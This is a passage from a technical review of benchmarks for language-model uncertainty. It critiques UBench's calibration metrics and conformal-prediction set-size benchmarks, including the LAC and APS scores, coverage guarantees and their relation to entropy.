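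The ranking for the seven reasoning datasets has a similar problem. Llama 3 8B came first with a mean of 22.88 and GPT-4o third with 26.51, although Llama's ECE was 16.01% and GPT-4o's was 6.01%. A model that can do the arithmetic will put most answers at either extreme. A few answers in the middle ranges can then produce large gaps, which count in full toward the MCE and heavily toward the ACE.

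The paper's findings about model size also depend on the metric. Wang and colleagues report that reliability fell with size in two families. From the smaller to the larger model, the mean rose from 32.09 to 34.59 for Llama 3.1 and from 33.34 to 34.59 for InternLM 2.5. But the ECE improved in both families, from 21.19% to 18.56% for Llama and from 26.10% to 22.21% for InternLM. Qwen 2.5 showed no clear trend up to 32 billion parameters, and then its ECE fell from 27.45% to 13.00% at 72 billion. The largest model in each of the three families had the lowest ECE, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that larger models are less reliable.

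All 20 models date from 2023 or 2024, so the results can't rank current models, although the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *UBench* (2025), appeared in July 2025. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, gives more recent evidence about stated confidence, but its scores are not comparable with UBench's because the task and the metric differ. Unlike UBench, it also includes questions about facts that people can verify but the model cannot access, so a well-calibrated model should report low confidence on them.

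### How the prompt and temperature change the scores

Wang and colleagues tested whether two parts of the prompt helped by removing them. One told the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), and the other gave it a role to play. Each cell in the table gives the mean of the four metrics, followed by the ECE.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GLM4-flash | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 30.13 / 17.65 | 28.75 / 17.03 | 30.09 / 17.79 |
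| No chain of thought | 30.29 / 20.55 | 33.89 / 26.65 | 33.97 / 26.76 |
| No role | 32.74 / 17.06 | 29.80 / 19.45 | 29.61 / 19.62 |
| Neither | 32.08 / 21.15 | 39.65 / 29.87 | 34.90 / 28.71 |

The chain-of-thought instruction helped the two GLM4 models most, cutting their ECE by about nine points. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-4 as less sensitive to it and suggest that GPT-4 may reason this way without being told. Removing the instruction raised GPT-4's ECE by about three points but lowered its MCE, so its mean barely changed. The role instruction had a smaller and less consistent effect. Removing both instructions raised the mean by an average of 5.9 points across the three models.

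Temperature seemed to have opposite effects on GPT-4 and the GLM4 models. The next table compares the lowest and highest settings tested for each model. GLM4-flash was tested only up to 1, the highest temperature its provider allows.

| Model | Highest temperature | Mean | ECE | MCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 | 26.80 → 36.24 | 17.25 → 21.63 | 44.94 → 64.58 |
| GLM4-flash | 1 | 28.75 → 22.72 | 17.03 → 17.04 | 50.79 → 37.16 |
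| GLM4 9B | 2 | 30.09 → 21.05 | 17.79 → 16.55 | 53.78 → 32.76 |

For the GLM4 models, Wang and colleagues suggest that higher temperatures lead to more reasoning in the response, which helps the model choose a better range. The two examples printed in the paper don't support this explanation. In both, the model writes its chosen letter before the reasoning at low and high temperatures, so the reasoning can't have influenced the choice.

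The ECE of the GLM4 models hardly changed, and most of the improvement came from metrics that are sensitive to ranges with few items. A more likely explanation is that random choices spread the items over more ranges. If a range goes from two items to twenty, its accuracy is less likely to be 0% or 100% by chance, so the largest gap tends to shrink. The same process could make GPT-4 look worse. On some datasets, it seems to have used only the top and bottom ranges at low temperature, so a few random choices elsewhere would put items in empty ranges and produce very large gaps there. Wang and colleagues don't publish the counts needed to check this.

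Wang and colleagues' last test compared 5, 10 and 20 ranges, using Qwen 2.5 7B on SWAG. The mean was 20.95 with five ranges, 18.04 with ten and 25.57 with twenty, and the ECE was also lowest with ten, at 23.22%. They take this as support for using ten ranges, but the test covered only one model and one dataset. The number of ranges itself also affects the ECE. With five ranges, the top midpoint is 90%, so even a model that made no mistakes would have an ECE of 10%, compared with 5% for ten ranges. This could account for much of the 6.5-point difference in ECE between five and ten ranges. It can't explain why twenty ranges did worse, because a model that made no mistakes would have an even lower ECE with twenty.

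### A model that always gives the same answer

Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a reliable model should be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but none of their four metrics directly tests this. Suppose a model always chooses 50–60%, whatever the question. If half the candidate answers are right, its confidence is 55% and its accuracy is 50%, so its ECE is 5%. Because all the items fall in one range, the other three metrics and the mean of all four are also 5%. This model would beat GPT-4o's mean of 25.92, even though it is equally confident in right and wrong answers. By ECE, it would beat GPT-4o on 19 of the 24 datasets.

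A perfect judge would put every right answer in the 90–100% range and every wrong one in the 0–10% range. It would also score 5% on all four metrics, because the software uses the midpoint of each range, which leaves a gap of five points in both. A less accurate judge could score better. If 5% of the answers in its top range were wrong and 5% in its bottom range were right, every gap would be zero.

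The problem doesn't require an exactly even split of right and wrong answers, because at least one of the ten midpoints is always within five percentage points of the share that is right. If that share were 55%, the model that always chose 50–60% would have an ECE of zero and score better than the perfect judge.

UBench could detect the problem by also reporting AUROC or the Brier score, which both depend on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The table compares the two hypothetical judges with GPT-4, using the counts that fit GPT-4's published scores. On GSM8K, those counts are 118 items in the top range (94 right) and 82 in the bottom range (6 right).

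| Judge | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 5.0% | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Always 50–60% | 5.0% | 0.50 | 0.253 |
| GPT-4 on MultiArith | 5.4% | 0.93 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4 on GSM8K | 10.0% | 0.85 | 0.138 |

On GSM8K, GPT-4's ECE is twice as bad as that of a model that always chooses 50–60%, but GPT-4 does much better on the other two measures. A user could also use labelled examples to find that about 80% of the answers GPT-4 rates in its top range are right, compared with about 7% in its bottom range, and adjust the ratings to match. Adjustment couldn't help the model that always chooses 50–60%, because it gives every answer the same score.

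Anyone with UBench's stored responses could calculate AUROC and the Brier score without writing new questions or querying the models again. Each item already has a label, and each response has a confidence.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that results on multiple-choice questions depend on how well a model follows instructions, and that models can favour an option because of its position. Position bias is a particular problem here because the prompt always lists the ranges in the same order. A model that favours the middle of the list would look unsure, and could score well for the same reason as the constant model. Reversing the order of the ranges on some items would show whether a model's choices depend on the confidence each range represents or on its place in the list.

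Wang et al. also note that UBench covers only four kinds of ability and includes no images or other media, and that they did not test how fine-tuning or quantisation affects the results. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. This can change the logits slightly, so a quantised model may not have the same calibration as the original.

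## How does a conformal benchmark score a model, and what does set size show?

In UBench, a model rates one answer at a time. A conformal benchmark instead uses the model's probabilities for all the options, with labelled questions to set the minimum probability an option needs to be included in the prediction set. It then reports the average set size as the measure of the model's uncertainty.

### From labelled questions to a threshold

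Benchmarks use split conformal prediction, which divides the labelled questions into a calibration set and a test set. The method needs a score $s(x, y)$ that is higher the worse answer $y$ fits the model's output for question $x$. For each of the $n$ calibration questions, the researcher computes the score of the right answer. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the researcher accepts and the brackets mean rounding up:

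$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

For a test question, the prediction set contains every option whose score does not exceed the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le \hat q \,\}$$

With 19 calibration questions and an error rate of 10%, $k$ is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Suppose the score is one minus the option's probability, and the 18th smallest score is 0.72. An option then needs a probability of at least 0.28 to be included in the set. If the model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the set contains the first two.

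The 90% guarantee follows from ranking the score of the test question's right answer together with the 19 calibration scores. If the questions are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the right answer's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set contains the right answer exactly when its score is below the 18th smallest calibration score, which means that it is among the 18 smallest of the 20 scores. The probability of this is 18/20, or 90%.

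In general, the probability is $k/(n+1)$. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, state the resulting limits for distinct scores:

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P\bigl(y_{\text{right}} \in C(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

This argument holds however good or bad the model is. A poor model also reaches 90% coverage, but it needs larger sets to do so, which is why a benchmark can compare models by set size.

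The 90% coverage is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a small set can give a threshold that is far too strict or too lenient. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (Walls, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a beta distribution for the coverage of a fixed calibration set. With 19 calibration questions, its standard deviation is 6.5 percentage points, and about 8% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%. The standard deviation falls to 0.4 points with 5,000 questions. With fewer than nine questions and a 10% error rate, $k$ is larger than $n$, so no threshold exists and every prediction set must contain all the options.

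### Two scores for the same probabilities

The score in the example is LAC, short for "least ambiguous set-valued classifiers". If $f(x)_y$ is the probability the model gives to option $y$, the formula is:

$$s_{\text{LAC}}(x,y) = 1 - f(x)_y$$

Adaptive prediction sets (APS) use a different score. They add up the probabilities of all the options that are at least as probable as $y$, including $y$ itself:

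$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{j:\, f(x)_j \ge f(x)_y} f(x)_j$$

For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the APS scores are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. APS has its own threshold, computed from the APS scores of the calibration questions. If that threshold were 0.95, the set would again contain two answers.

LAC and APS scores differ more when the model is very unsure. Suppose four options have probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23. With the LAC threshold of 0.72, an option needs a probability of at least 0.28, so the set is empty. The APS scores are 0.27, 0.53, 0.77 and 1.0, so the APS set contains three options. When a set is empty, Ye and colleagues add the most probable option. The model can therefore get a set of one when it is almost guessing, just as it can when it is confident.

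When probabilities are accurate, LAC gives the smallest sets on average, but its sets can include the correct answer too rarely on hard questions and too often on easy ones. APS is meant to reduce this imbalance but gives larger sets. Set size thus depends on the score as well as the model. For example, Zeng, Prabhu and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models*, use a score that accounts for how much an option's probability varies, such as between wordings of a prompt. When that variation is informative, their score gives smaller sets for the same model and target coverage.

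### Five tasks and eleven small models

In *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (2023), Kumar, Lu and colleagues applied LAC to 16 MMLU subjects with a single model, LLaMA-13B. Its prediction sets were larger in hard subjects, such as formal logic and college chemistry, than in easy ones such as marketing. In a NeurIPS 2024 paper, Ye and colleagues turned the procedure into a benchmark for comparing models.

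The benchmark has five tasks with 10,000 questions each. One task uses MMLU, and another uses the reading test CosmosQA. In HellaSwag, the model chooses how a described event continues. In HaluDial, it picks a reply in a dialogue, and in HaluSum, it picks a summary of a news article. Every question has six options, including "I don't know" and "None of the above", which are never the right answer.

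The prompt contains between one and five solved examples, depending on the task. Software converts the logits of the letters A to F into probabilities. Half of the questions are used for calibration and half for testing, and the target error rate is 10%. Ye and colleagues average the results over LAC and APS, and over three prompt wordings. Their results changed little when they used 10% of the data for calibration instead of 50%.

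The table gives averages over the five tasks for the 11 models with 6 to 14 billion parameters.

| Model | Accuracy | LAC coverage | LAC set size | APS coverage | APS set size | Mean set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B | 74.0% | 90.7% | 1.64 | 95.2% | 2.70 | 2.17 |
| Yi-6B | 69.0% | 90.2% | 1.98 | 94.0% | 2.74 | 2.36 |
| Gemma-7B | 65.7% | 90.5% | 2.07 | 94.4% | 2.68 | 2.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.1% | 90.2% | 2.14 | 93.4% | 2.71 | 2.43 |
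| Llama-2-13B | 60.4% | 90.3% | 2.31 | 92.9% | 2.82 | 2.56 |
| Qwen-7B | 59.9% | 90.1% | 2.21 | 94.0% | 3.04 | 2.63 |
| InternLM-7B | 49.3% | 90.2% | 3.22 | 91.7% | 3.61 | 3.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 90.1% | 3.03 | 90.9% | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 45.9% | 89.9% | 3.03 | 91.1% | 3.23 | 3.13 |
| MPT-7B | 27.2% | 90.3% | 3.57 | 90.1% | 3.57 | 3.57 |
| Falcon-7B | 24.8% | 90.2% | 3.75 | 90.2% | 3.74 | 3.75 |

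Ye and colleagues conclude that more accurate models can be less certain, that larger models can be less certain than smaller ones, and that instruction tuning tends to increase uncertainty. They also tried the method on free-text questions, where the coverage guarantee no longer holds.

Larger models often had smaller prediction sets, but there were several exceptions. In the Qwen series, set size generally fell as models grew from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, although on MMLU the 7-billion model had larger sets than the smallest one. The decrease was less consistent beyond 14 billion. On CosmosQA and HaluDial, Qwen-72B was more accurate than Qwen-14B but had larger sets. In the Llama 2 series, average set size fell with each increase in model size, at every error rate from 5% to 30%.

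Instruction tuning had a more consistent effect, usually making the sets larger. With the prompt format used for the base models, all three tuned Llama 2 models had larger sets than their base versions, even though the two smaller ones were more accurate. With a chat format, accuracy fell and the sets grew. The tuned Falcon models also had larger sets in both formats. DeepSeek was a partial exception. Tuning improved its accuracy in both formats, and with the base format only the 7-billion-parameter model had larger sets.

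### Why some accurate models have large sets

Ye and colleagues single out four pairs of models to show that a more accurate model can be less certain. In each pair, the more accurate model has the larger average set size. This pattern changes when the two scores are separated. Each cell lists the more accurate model first.

| Task | Models | Accuracy | LAC set size | APS set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
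| MMLU | Qwen-7B / Llama-2-7B | 55.2% / 45.6% | 2.82 / 3.05 | 3.70 / 3.35 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen-14B / Yi-6B | 91.0% / 76.5% | 1.01 / 1.53 | 3.03 / 2.22 |
| HaluDial | InternLM-7B / MPT-7B | 43.7% / 24.4% | 3.54 / 3.62 | 3.71 / 3.55 |
| HaluSum | InternLM-7B / Falcon-7B | 34.4% / 24.7% | 4.43 / 3.93 | 4.51 / 3.91 |

With LAC alone, three of the four reversals disappear. The most striking result is on HellaSwag, where LAC ranks Qwen-14B first among the 11 models and APS ranks it sixth.

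Part of the explanation is that the models' coverage differed. On HellaSwag, Qwen-14B's APS sets contained the right answer 99.2% of the time, and Yi-6B's 94.9%. With 5,000 calibration questions and distinct scores, coverage should average at most 90.02%, and chance would rarely move it by more than a point or two. A model needs larger sets to cover 99% of questions than to cover 90%.

The likely cause is the way the benchmark combines APS with its rule for empty sets. Suppose a confident and accurate model has an APS threshold of 0.999. If it gives the right answer to a question a probability of 0.9999, even that answer's score is above the threshold, so the set is empty. The software then adds the most probable option, which is right. Such questions count towards the 10% of misses that the threshold was set to permit, so adding their right answers back pushes coverage towards 100%.

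The same high threshold inflates other sets. If the six probabilities are 0.97, 0.02, 0.006, 0.002, 0.0015 and 0.0005, the running total first exceeds 0.999 at the fifth option, so the set contains the first four options even though the model assigns 97% probability to one. Rounding may make this worse by creating ties between scores that are almost exactly 1.

Zhang and Bates use a randomised version of APS that avoids the empty sets without a special rule. It multiplies the probability of the option being scored by a random number between 0 and 1 before adding it to the total. An option with a probability of 0.9999 can then score anywhere between 0 and 0.9999, so it nearly always enters the set.

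Because the scores disagree, Ye and colleagues average them. The average still doesn't compare the models at equal coverage, because it includes APS sets with coverage between 90% and 95%. Comparing set sizes at the same measured coverage would be fairer. Until someone does this, the LAC column is the better guide, because every model's average coverage there is within one percentage point of 90%.

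Unequal coverage may also explain some of the findings about scale and tuning. On CosmosQA, Qwen-14B's LAC sets had an average size of 1.00, which leaves no room for improvement, so Qwen-72B's larger average probably comes from APS. Instruction tuning often makes a model's probabilities more extreme, and this version of APS goes wrong when they are. The published averages for tuned models combine the two scores, so they can't show how much of the effect would remain with LAC alone.

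### Image questions and the same reversal

*Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, by Kostumov, Nutfullin and colleagues (2024), extended conformal benchmarking to models that answer questions about images. According to Azad, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Saying "Maybe"*, that study mainly examined whether uncertainty agrees with accuracy and how both change with model size.

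Azad and colleagues tested 18 newer models on six datasets, including school science, university exams, mathematics and medical images. They conclude that larger models are consistently better at expressing uncertainty. The InternVL3 results support this, as the average set fell from 4.6 options with 1 billion parameters to 4.1 with 2 billion and 3.7 with 8 billion. The Qwen 2.5 VL results fit less well. On the university-level questions of MMMU, the 72-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 3-billion one (52.9% against 40.6%), but its average set was larger (3.5 against 3.3).

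APS is again responsible for the larger model's larger sets. On MMMU, the larger Qwen model had a set size of 3.8 with APS, against 3.3 for the smaller model, but with LAC its sets were slightly smaller, at 3.0 against 3.1. Over all six datasets, going from 3 to 72 billion parameters raised the APS set size from 4.4 to 4.6 but lowered the LAC set size from 4.0 to 3.6.

The paper defines its third score as the gap between the two highest probabilities, which is the same for every option of a question. A threshold on this gap would keep either all the options or none, so reaching 90% coverage would require keeping every option on most questions. Yet the reported average set size for this score is as low as 1.0 on ScienceQA, so the software probably used a different formula from the printed one.

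The overall averages also mix datasets with different numbers of options. MMMU-Pro has up to ten options per question, and its average set size ranged from 7.4 to 9.1, compared with 1.6 to 2.9 on ScienceQA. A small relative improvement on MMMU-Pro can therefore change a model's overall average more than a large one on ScienceQA. Dividing each set size by the number of options would reduce this effect.

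### Does set size measure more than accuracy?

In the benchmark by Ye and colleagues, the 11 models rank in nearly the same order by average accuracy as by average set size. The rank correlation is 0.97, where 1 means identical orders. The first six models are in the same order in both rankings, and only InternLM-7B moves by more than one place, from seventh by accuracy to ninth by set size. The correlation is lower on individual tasks, ranging from 0.81 on HaluSum to 0.95 on HellaSwag.

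These correlations come from only 11 models, whose accuracy ranges from 25% to 74%. Such wide gaps make it easy for two measures to agree. Among models with similar accuracy, the order by set size might differ much more.

Accuracy and set size are bound to agree to some extent because both depend on how highly the model ranks the right answer. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model ranks the right answer first. Set size reflects how many options the benchmark has to keep so that the right answer is among them 90% of the time, which is usually fewer for a more accurate model.

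Blind guessing needs an average of 3.6 options per set to reach 90% coverage. Each question has six options, but only A to D can be right, and they are right about equally often, so a blindly chosen set of $m$ of these four contains the right answer with probability $m/4$. MPT-7B averages 3.57 options and Falcon-7B 3.75, so the weakest models show almost no knowledge of the answers. An average of 3.6 is therefore a poor score, although it is near the middle of a scale from 1 to 6.

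InternLM-7B's average set size on HaluSum is 4.47, larger than a set of all four possible answers, even though its 34% accuracy is above the 25% expected by chance. Any set with more than four options must include "I don't know" or "None of the above", which are never correct, so the large average comes partly from the probability the model gave these options. A model that gives "I don't know" more probability when it lacks the answer is behaving sensibly, but this benchmark scores it as more uncertain than a model that has learned to ignore that option.

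Set size does add information that accuracy misses when a model can rule out wrong options without finding the right one. HaluSum questions originally had two options, and Ye and colleagues added two more from other questions. A model that understands the article should be able to rule out the added options even if it can't choose between the original two. Qwen-7B and InternLM-7B had similar accuracy on this task, at 32.5% and 34.4%, but their LAC sets averaged 2.93 and 4.43 options.

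Set size stops distinguishing models once their accuracy passes 90%. Such a model can reach the 90% coverage target with its first choice alone, and the benchmark never reports a set smaller than one. Qwen-14B had reached this point with LAC on CosmosQA and HellaSwag. A stricter error rate, such as 1%, would restore some of the differences in set size, but the threshold would then depend on the 1% of calibration questions with the worst scores, which probably include many of the mislabelled ones.

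### Overconfidence leaves little trace

Ye and colleagues also varied the softmax temperature from 0.2 to 10 for InternLM-7B and found that coverage and set size stayed fairly stable. Calibration largely offsets the change in temperature because the threshold shifts with the probabilities. This stability is an advantage over response spread, which can change greatly with temperature.

For the same reason, set size barely reflects overconfidence. On a test with two options per question, two models could always favour the same option, but the second could give it 95% whenever the first gives it 70%, and be more extreme in the same way on every other question. Their calibration scores would then be in the same order, so their LAC sets would be identical. But the second model's raw probabilities would mislead users much more often. A benchmark that reports set size therefore still needs ECE or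 the Brier score to show whether the raw probabilities can be trusted.

An early version of the benchmark tried to combine accuracy and set size in one number, uncertainty-aware accuracy (UAcc), where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of options:

$$\text{UAcc} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{\text{set size}} \sqrt{|\mathcal{Y}|}$$

Ye and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract no longer mentions the metric, and gives no reason. The formula has flaws that would justify dropping it. Qwen-14B would score 129% on CosmosQA, so the score can't be read as a kind of accuracy. Adding two options that no model chose would raise every score by 22%, because the square root of six is that much larger than the square root of four.

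UAcc also counts much the same ability twice. Qwen-14B's average accuracy is about three times Falcon-7B's, but its UAcc, calculated from the averages in the table, is more than five times as high. Accuracy and set size are easier to interpret separately.

### Coverage on average and coverage where it matters

Prediction sets with 90% coverage overall can have lower coverage for some kinds of question. If half of a benchmark is easy and half is hard, the sets could contain the right answer for every easy question but only 80% of the hard ones. A user who mostly asks hard questions would then see nearly twice the promised 10% error rate.

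InternLM-7B's results on MMLU show this kind of gap. Ye and colleagues grouped the questions by set size and measured the accuracy of the model's first choice in each group.

| Options in the set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with LAC | 80.4% | 59.8% | 40.6% | 40.1% | 31.5% | 13.4% |
| Accuracy with APS | 92.7% | 82.2% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 34.9% | – |

Models are less accurate on questions with larger prediction sets, so set size can be used to flag individual questions a model may get wrong, as well as to compare models. When a set has only one option, that option is the model's first choice, so accuracy and coverage are the same. But with LAC, these one-option sets contained the right answer only 80% of the time, while average coverage on the task was 89%. With APS, they contained it 93% of the time.

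Kumar and colleagues found a smaller problem. In most of their 16 subjects, LAC sets with one option contained the correct answer close to 90% of the time. This may be partly because they calculated a separate threshold for each subject, while the benchmark uses one threshold for 57 subjects. Separate thresholds need more labelled data. Some of their subjects had only about 50 calibration questions, so coverage would typically vary by about four percentage points between random splits. They averaged over 100 splits.

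Walls and colleagues explain that the threshold comes mainly from the most common classes, so sets tend to include the right answer too often when its class is common and too seldom when its class is rare. Computing a threshold for each class restores the balance but makes the sets larger. The imbalance matters little for the letters in a multiple-choice benchmark, since each of A to D is right about equally often. It would matter for a medical benchmark in which the options were always the same diagnoses and one of them was rare.

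The average guarantee may not hold if the calibration questions differ from the questions the model is later tested on. Suppose the calibration questions come from an easy subject, where 90% of right answers have a probability of at least 0.5. The LAC threshold then excludes every answer below 0.5. In a harder subject, the right answer may often have a probability of only 0.3, so the sets omit it more often. Because the sets remain small, the model still looks as certain as before.

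Kumar and colleagues tested this by calibrating on one subject and testing on another. Coverage in business ethics was only about 83% with thresholds calibrated on high-school computer science. Coverage was closer to the target for similar subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the test on MMLU-Pro, which is harder than MMLU and has up to ten options per question. When the calibration and test questions came from different subjects, an existing conformal method left the right answer out of its set on 13.6–15.3% of questions, depending on the model. A score that also used the models' internal layers reduced this to 11.0–12.8% and cut the average set from 2.17 to 1.80 options. The results table doesn't include the target error rate, so it is better evidence of the difference between the methods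 than of how far they exceeded the target. The new score also doesn't guarantee the target error rate when the calibration and test subjects differ.

Benchmarks avoid the problem within their own data by splitting each dataset at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable. Their guarantee doesn't extend to a user's own questions. If a model's training data included the benchmark, for instance, it may have included both halves equally often. Coverage on the test half would still be about 90%, but the threshold would be too strict for questions that weren't in the training data.

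### What theory says about set size

Correia and colleagues (2024) connect set size with entropy. As Zhang and Bates describe it, their result puts an upper limit on the entropy of the right answer, given the size and coverage of the sets. The simplest limit of this type is a version of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. If every set keeps $m$ of $K$ options and a share $\varepsilon$ of the sets miss the right answer, then:

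$$H \le h(\varepsilon) + (1-\varepsilon)\ln m + \varepsilon \ln (K-m), \qquad h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\ln\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the right answer for someone who sees only the set. The three terms account for uncertainty about whether the set contains the answer, which member is right if it does, and which other option is right if it doesn't. With six options and a 10% miss rate, the limit is 0.49 nats for sets of one and 1.09 for sets of two, compared with 1.79 for someone who knows nothing.

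This supports reading small sets as a sign of low uncertainty, but large sets don't necessarily show high uncertainty. They only raise the upper limit on entropy, and the true entropy may be far below it. For example, a poor model can produce large sets because it fails to find a question's obvious answer.

Zhang and Bates treat the choice of a set as a decision with penalties. Each option in the set adds a penalty of 1, and missing the right answer adds $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Including an option with probability $p$ therefore adds 1 and reduces the penalty for a miss by $p/\lambda$ on average, so the best set keeps every option with a probability of at least $\lambda$, which is the LAC rule. With $\lambda = 0.28$, as in the earlier example, the set of two has an expected penalty of 2 + 0.1/0.28 = 2.36, compared with 2.43 for the first option alone and 3 for all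 three.

The average cost of a model's sets then splits into two parts:

$$\text{average set size} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\lambda} = H_\lambda + D_\lambda$$

The term $H_\lambda$ is the loss that remains even if the model's probabilities are the true ones, and $D_\lambda$ is the extra loss from the model's errors. Tomov and colleagues split uncertainty into data uncertainty and model uncertainty with an equation of the same form, but they used log-probabilities instead of set size and misses.

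For a fair coin, a model with perfect probabilities needs both outcomes in its set, so the set size of two comes entirely from data uncertainty. When each question has one right answer, a perfect model needs only that answer, so $H_\lambda$ is 1 and any set size beyond that is model error. The equation therefore supports using set size to measure model uncertainty on benchmarks with a single right answer, but not on questions with several. Response spread is also limited to questions with a single right answer as a measure of model uncertainty.

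Set size doesn't capture the second term on the left, $\varepsilon/\lambda$. Suppose two models both average two answers per set and miss the right answer 10% of the time. If the first has a probability threshold $\lambda$ of 0.28, its model error is 2 − 1 + 0.1/0.28 = 1.36. If the second is overconfident, it often gives the right answer a tiny probability when it is wrong, so its threshold might be 0.02 and its model error would be 6. These errors aren't strictly comparable because they use different values of $\lambda$, but a benchmark that reports only set size would give both models the same score.

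The main theorem by Zhang and Bates concerns what happens when a model receives extra information, such as a sharper version of a blurred image. They define the information gained, $I_\lambda$, as the reduction in $H_\lambda$, and prove that its average over all values of $\lambda$ equals mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If the model's probabilities are exact and coverage doesn't change, the reduction in average set size lies between two values of this gain:

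$$I_{\lambda_2} \;\le\; \text{reduction in set size} \;\le\; I_{\lambda_1}$$

The values $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the probability thresholds before and after the model receives the information. With a real model, the limits widen to allow for its errors and for any difference in coverage. Comparing two language models on the same questions is a different problem, because no information is added and the models differ in their errors, which only widen the limits in the theorem.

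Experiments on 11 synthetic, tabular and image datasets support the theory, though none used language models. They also show, more clearly than the reversals caused by APS, that higher accuracy doesn't always come with smaller sets. On an artificial task with 40 classes, Zhang and Bates chose a classifier's inputs either to raise its accuracy or to shrink its sets. Choosing for accuracy gave 76.8% accuracy and an average set of 3.61 options, while choosing for set size gave 75.0% and 2.24 options. The task has many unlikely classes, and the inputs that best identify the most likely class aren't the ones that best rule out the others.

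In practice, too, set size can be only weakly correlated with entropy. Walls and colleagues found this on images of radio galaxies, using a form of conformal prediction that draws its calibration labels from the differing judgements of several human annotators. They suggest that the two measures capture different aspects of uncertainty, but the entropy came from a separately trained network, so the weak correlation may partly reflect differences between the two models.

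## Do the two approaches agree, and what does each cost?

On a multiple-choice question, response spread and conformal set size both depend on the probabilities the model gives to the options, so they should often agree about which models are uncertain. Few studies seem to have tested this, and a search for studies from 2025 and 2026 that rank the same language models by both measures found none. The available comparisons are narrower, and most cover only one or two models. Some recent work combines the two approaches. For example, *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calibrates semantic entropy with conformal prediction.

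### Entropy and set size on the same tasks

Ye and colleagues compared conformal sets with entropy-based sets for one model, InternLM-7B. They calculated the entropy from logits, but for one-letter answers, many samples at temperature 1 would give nearly the same value. They then converted the entropy to perplexity, which is the same as the effective number of answers used for response spread. With six options, perplexity lies between 1 and 6, so they read it as a set size. They don't explain how they turn a perplexity of 2.89 into a whole number of options. The last column of the table gives the ECE when the model's highest probability is used as its confidence.

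| Task | Conformal set size | Perplexity | Conformal coverage | Entropy coverage | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.49 | 2.89 | 90.68% | 83.44% | 15.83% |
| CosmosQA | 2.19 | 2.39 | 93.28% | 95.48% | 1.41% |
| HellaSwag | 3.28 | 3.97 | 90.10% | 96.25% | 3.75% |
| HaluDial | 3.63 | 3.42 | 90.40% | 86.80% | 12.45% |
| HaluSum | 4.47 | 4.33 | 90.34% | 87.13% | 9.62% |
| Average | 3.41 | 3.40 | 90.96% | 89.82% | 8.61% |

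Both measures put CosmosQA lowest and HaluSum highest, but they order the other three tasks differently. The rank correlation is 0.7, and about 12% of random orderings of five tasks would agree at least that well. This is weak evidence that the measures order tasks similarly for one model, and it doesn't show whether they would order models similarly.

The averages are almost identical, so the entropy sets weren't worse overall, but they were the wrong size for particular tasks. The three tasks where they fell short of 90% coverage also have the highest ECE. InternLM-7B was probably overconfident on those tasks, which made its entropy too low and its sets too small. The test also favours conformal prediction, because the conformal sets were tuned to 90% coverage using labelled questions, while the entropy sets had no coverage target.

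Entropy can't correct for overconfidence because it doesn't depend on which answer is right. Suppose two models always give four options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5%. The first always gives 70% to the right answer, and the second always gives it 5%. Both have an entropy of 1.26 bits and a perplexity of 2.4. A set of the two most probable options would always contain the right answer for the first model and never for the second. Conformal prediction with LAC would include options with a probability of at least 70% for the first model and at least 5% for the second, so the first model's sets would contain one option and the second's would contain all four.

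*URAG* (2026), a conformal benchmark for models that retrieve documents before answering, makes the same argument, pointing out that entropy stays the same when the options swap probabilities. But set size on any single question also stays the same, because a swap doesn't change how many options reach the threshold. Labels affect set size only through that threshold, which all the questions share. Set size can therefore help identify a model that is often wrong across a benchmark, but on a single question it can't show which option is right any more than entropy can.

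*URAG* also objects that entropy depends heavily on the softmax temperature. When Ye and colleagues varied the temperature for InternLM-7B, the conformal sets hardly changed. But low temperatures reduced both the perplexity and the coverage of the entropy sets, and high temperatures made the entropy sets large and uninformative.

### A small difference in calibration error

Ye and colleagues also compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of conformal prediction, entropy and the highest predicted probability on InternLM-7B. The averages over the five tasks were 8.35%, 8.46% and 8.61% respectively, from which Ye and colleagues conclude that conformal prediction is more reliable. The largest difference, 0.26 percentage points on one model and reported without error bars, is too small to support this conclusion.

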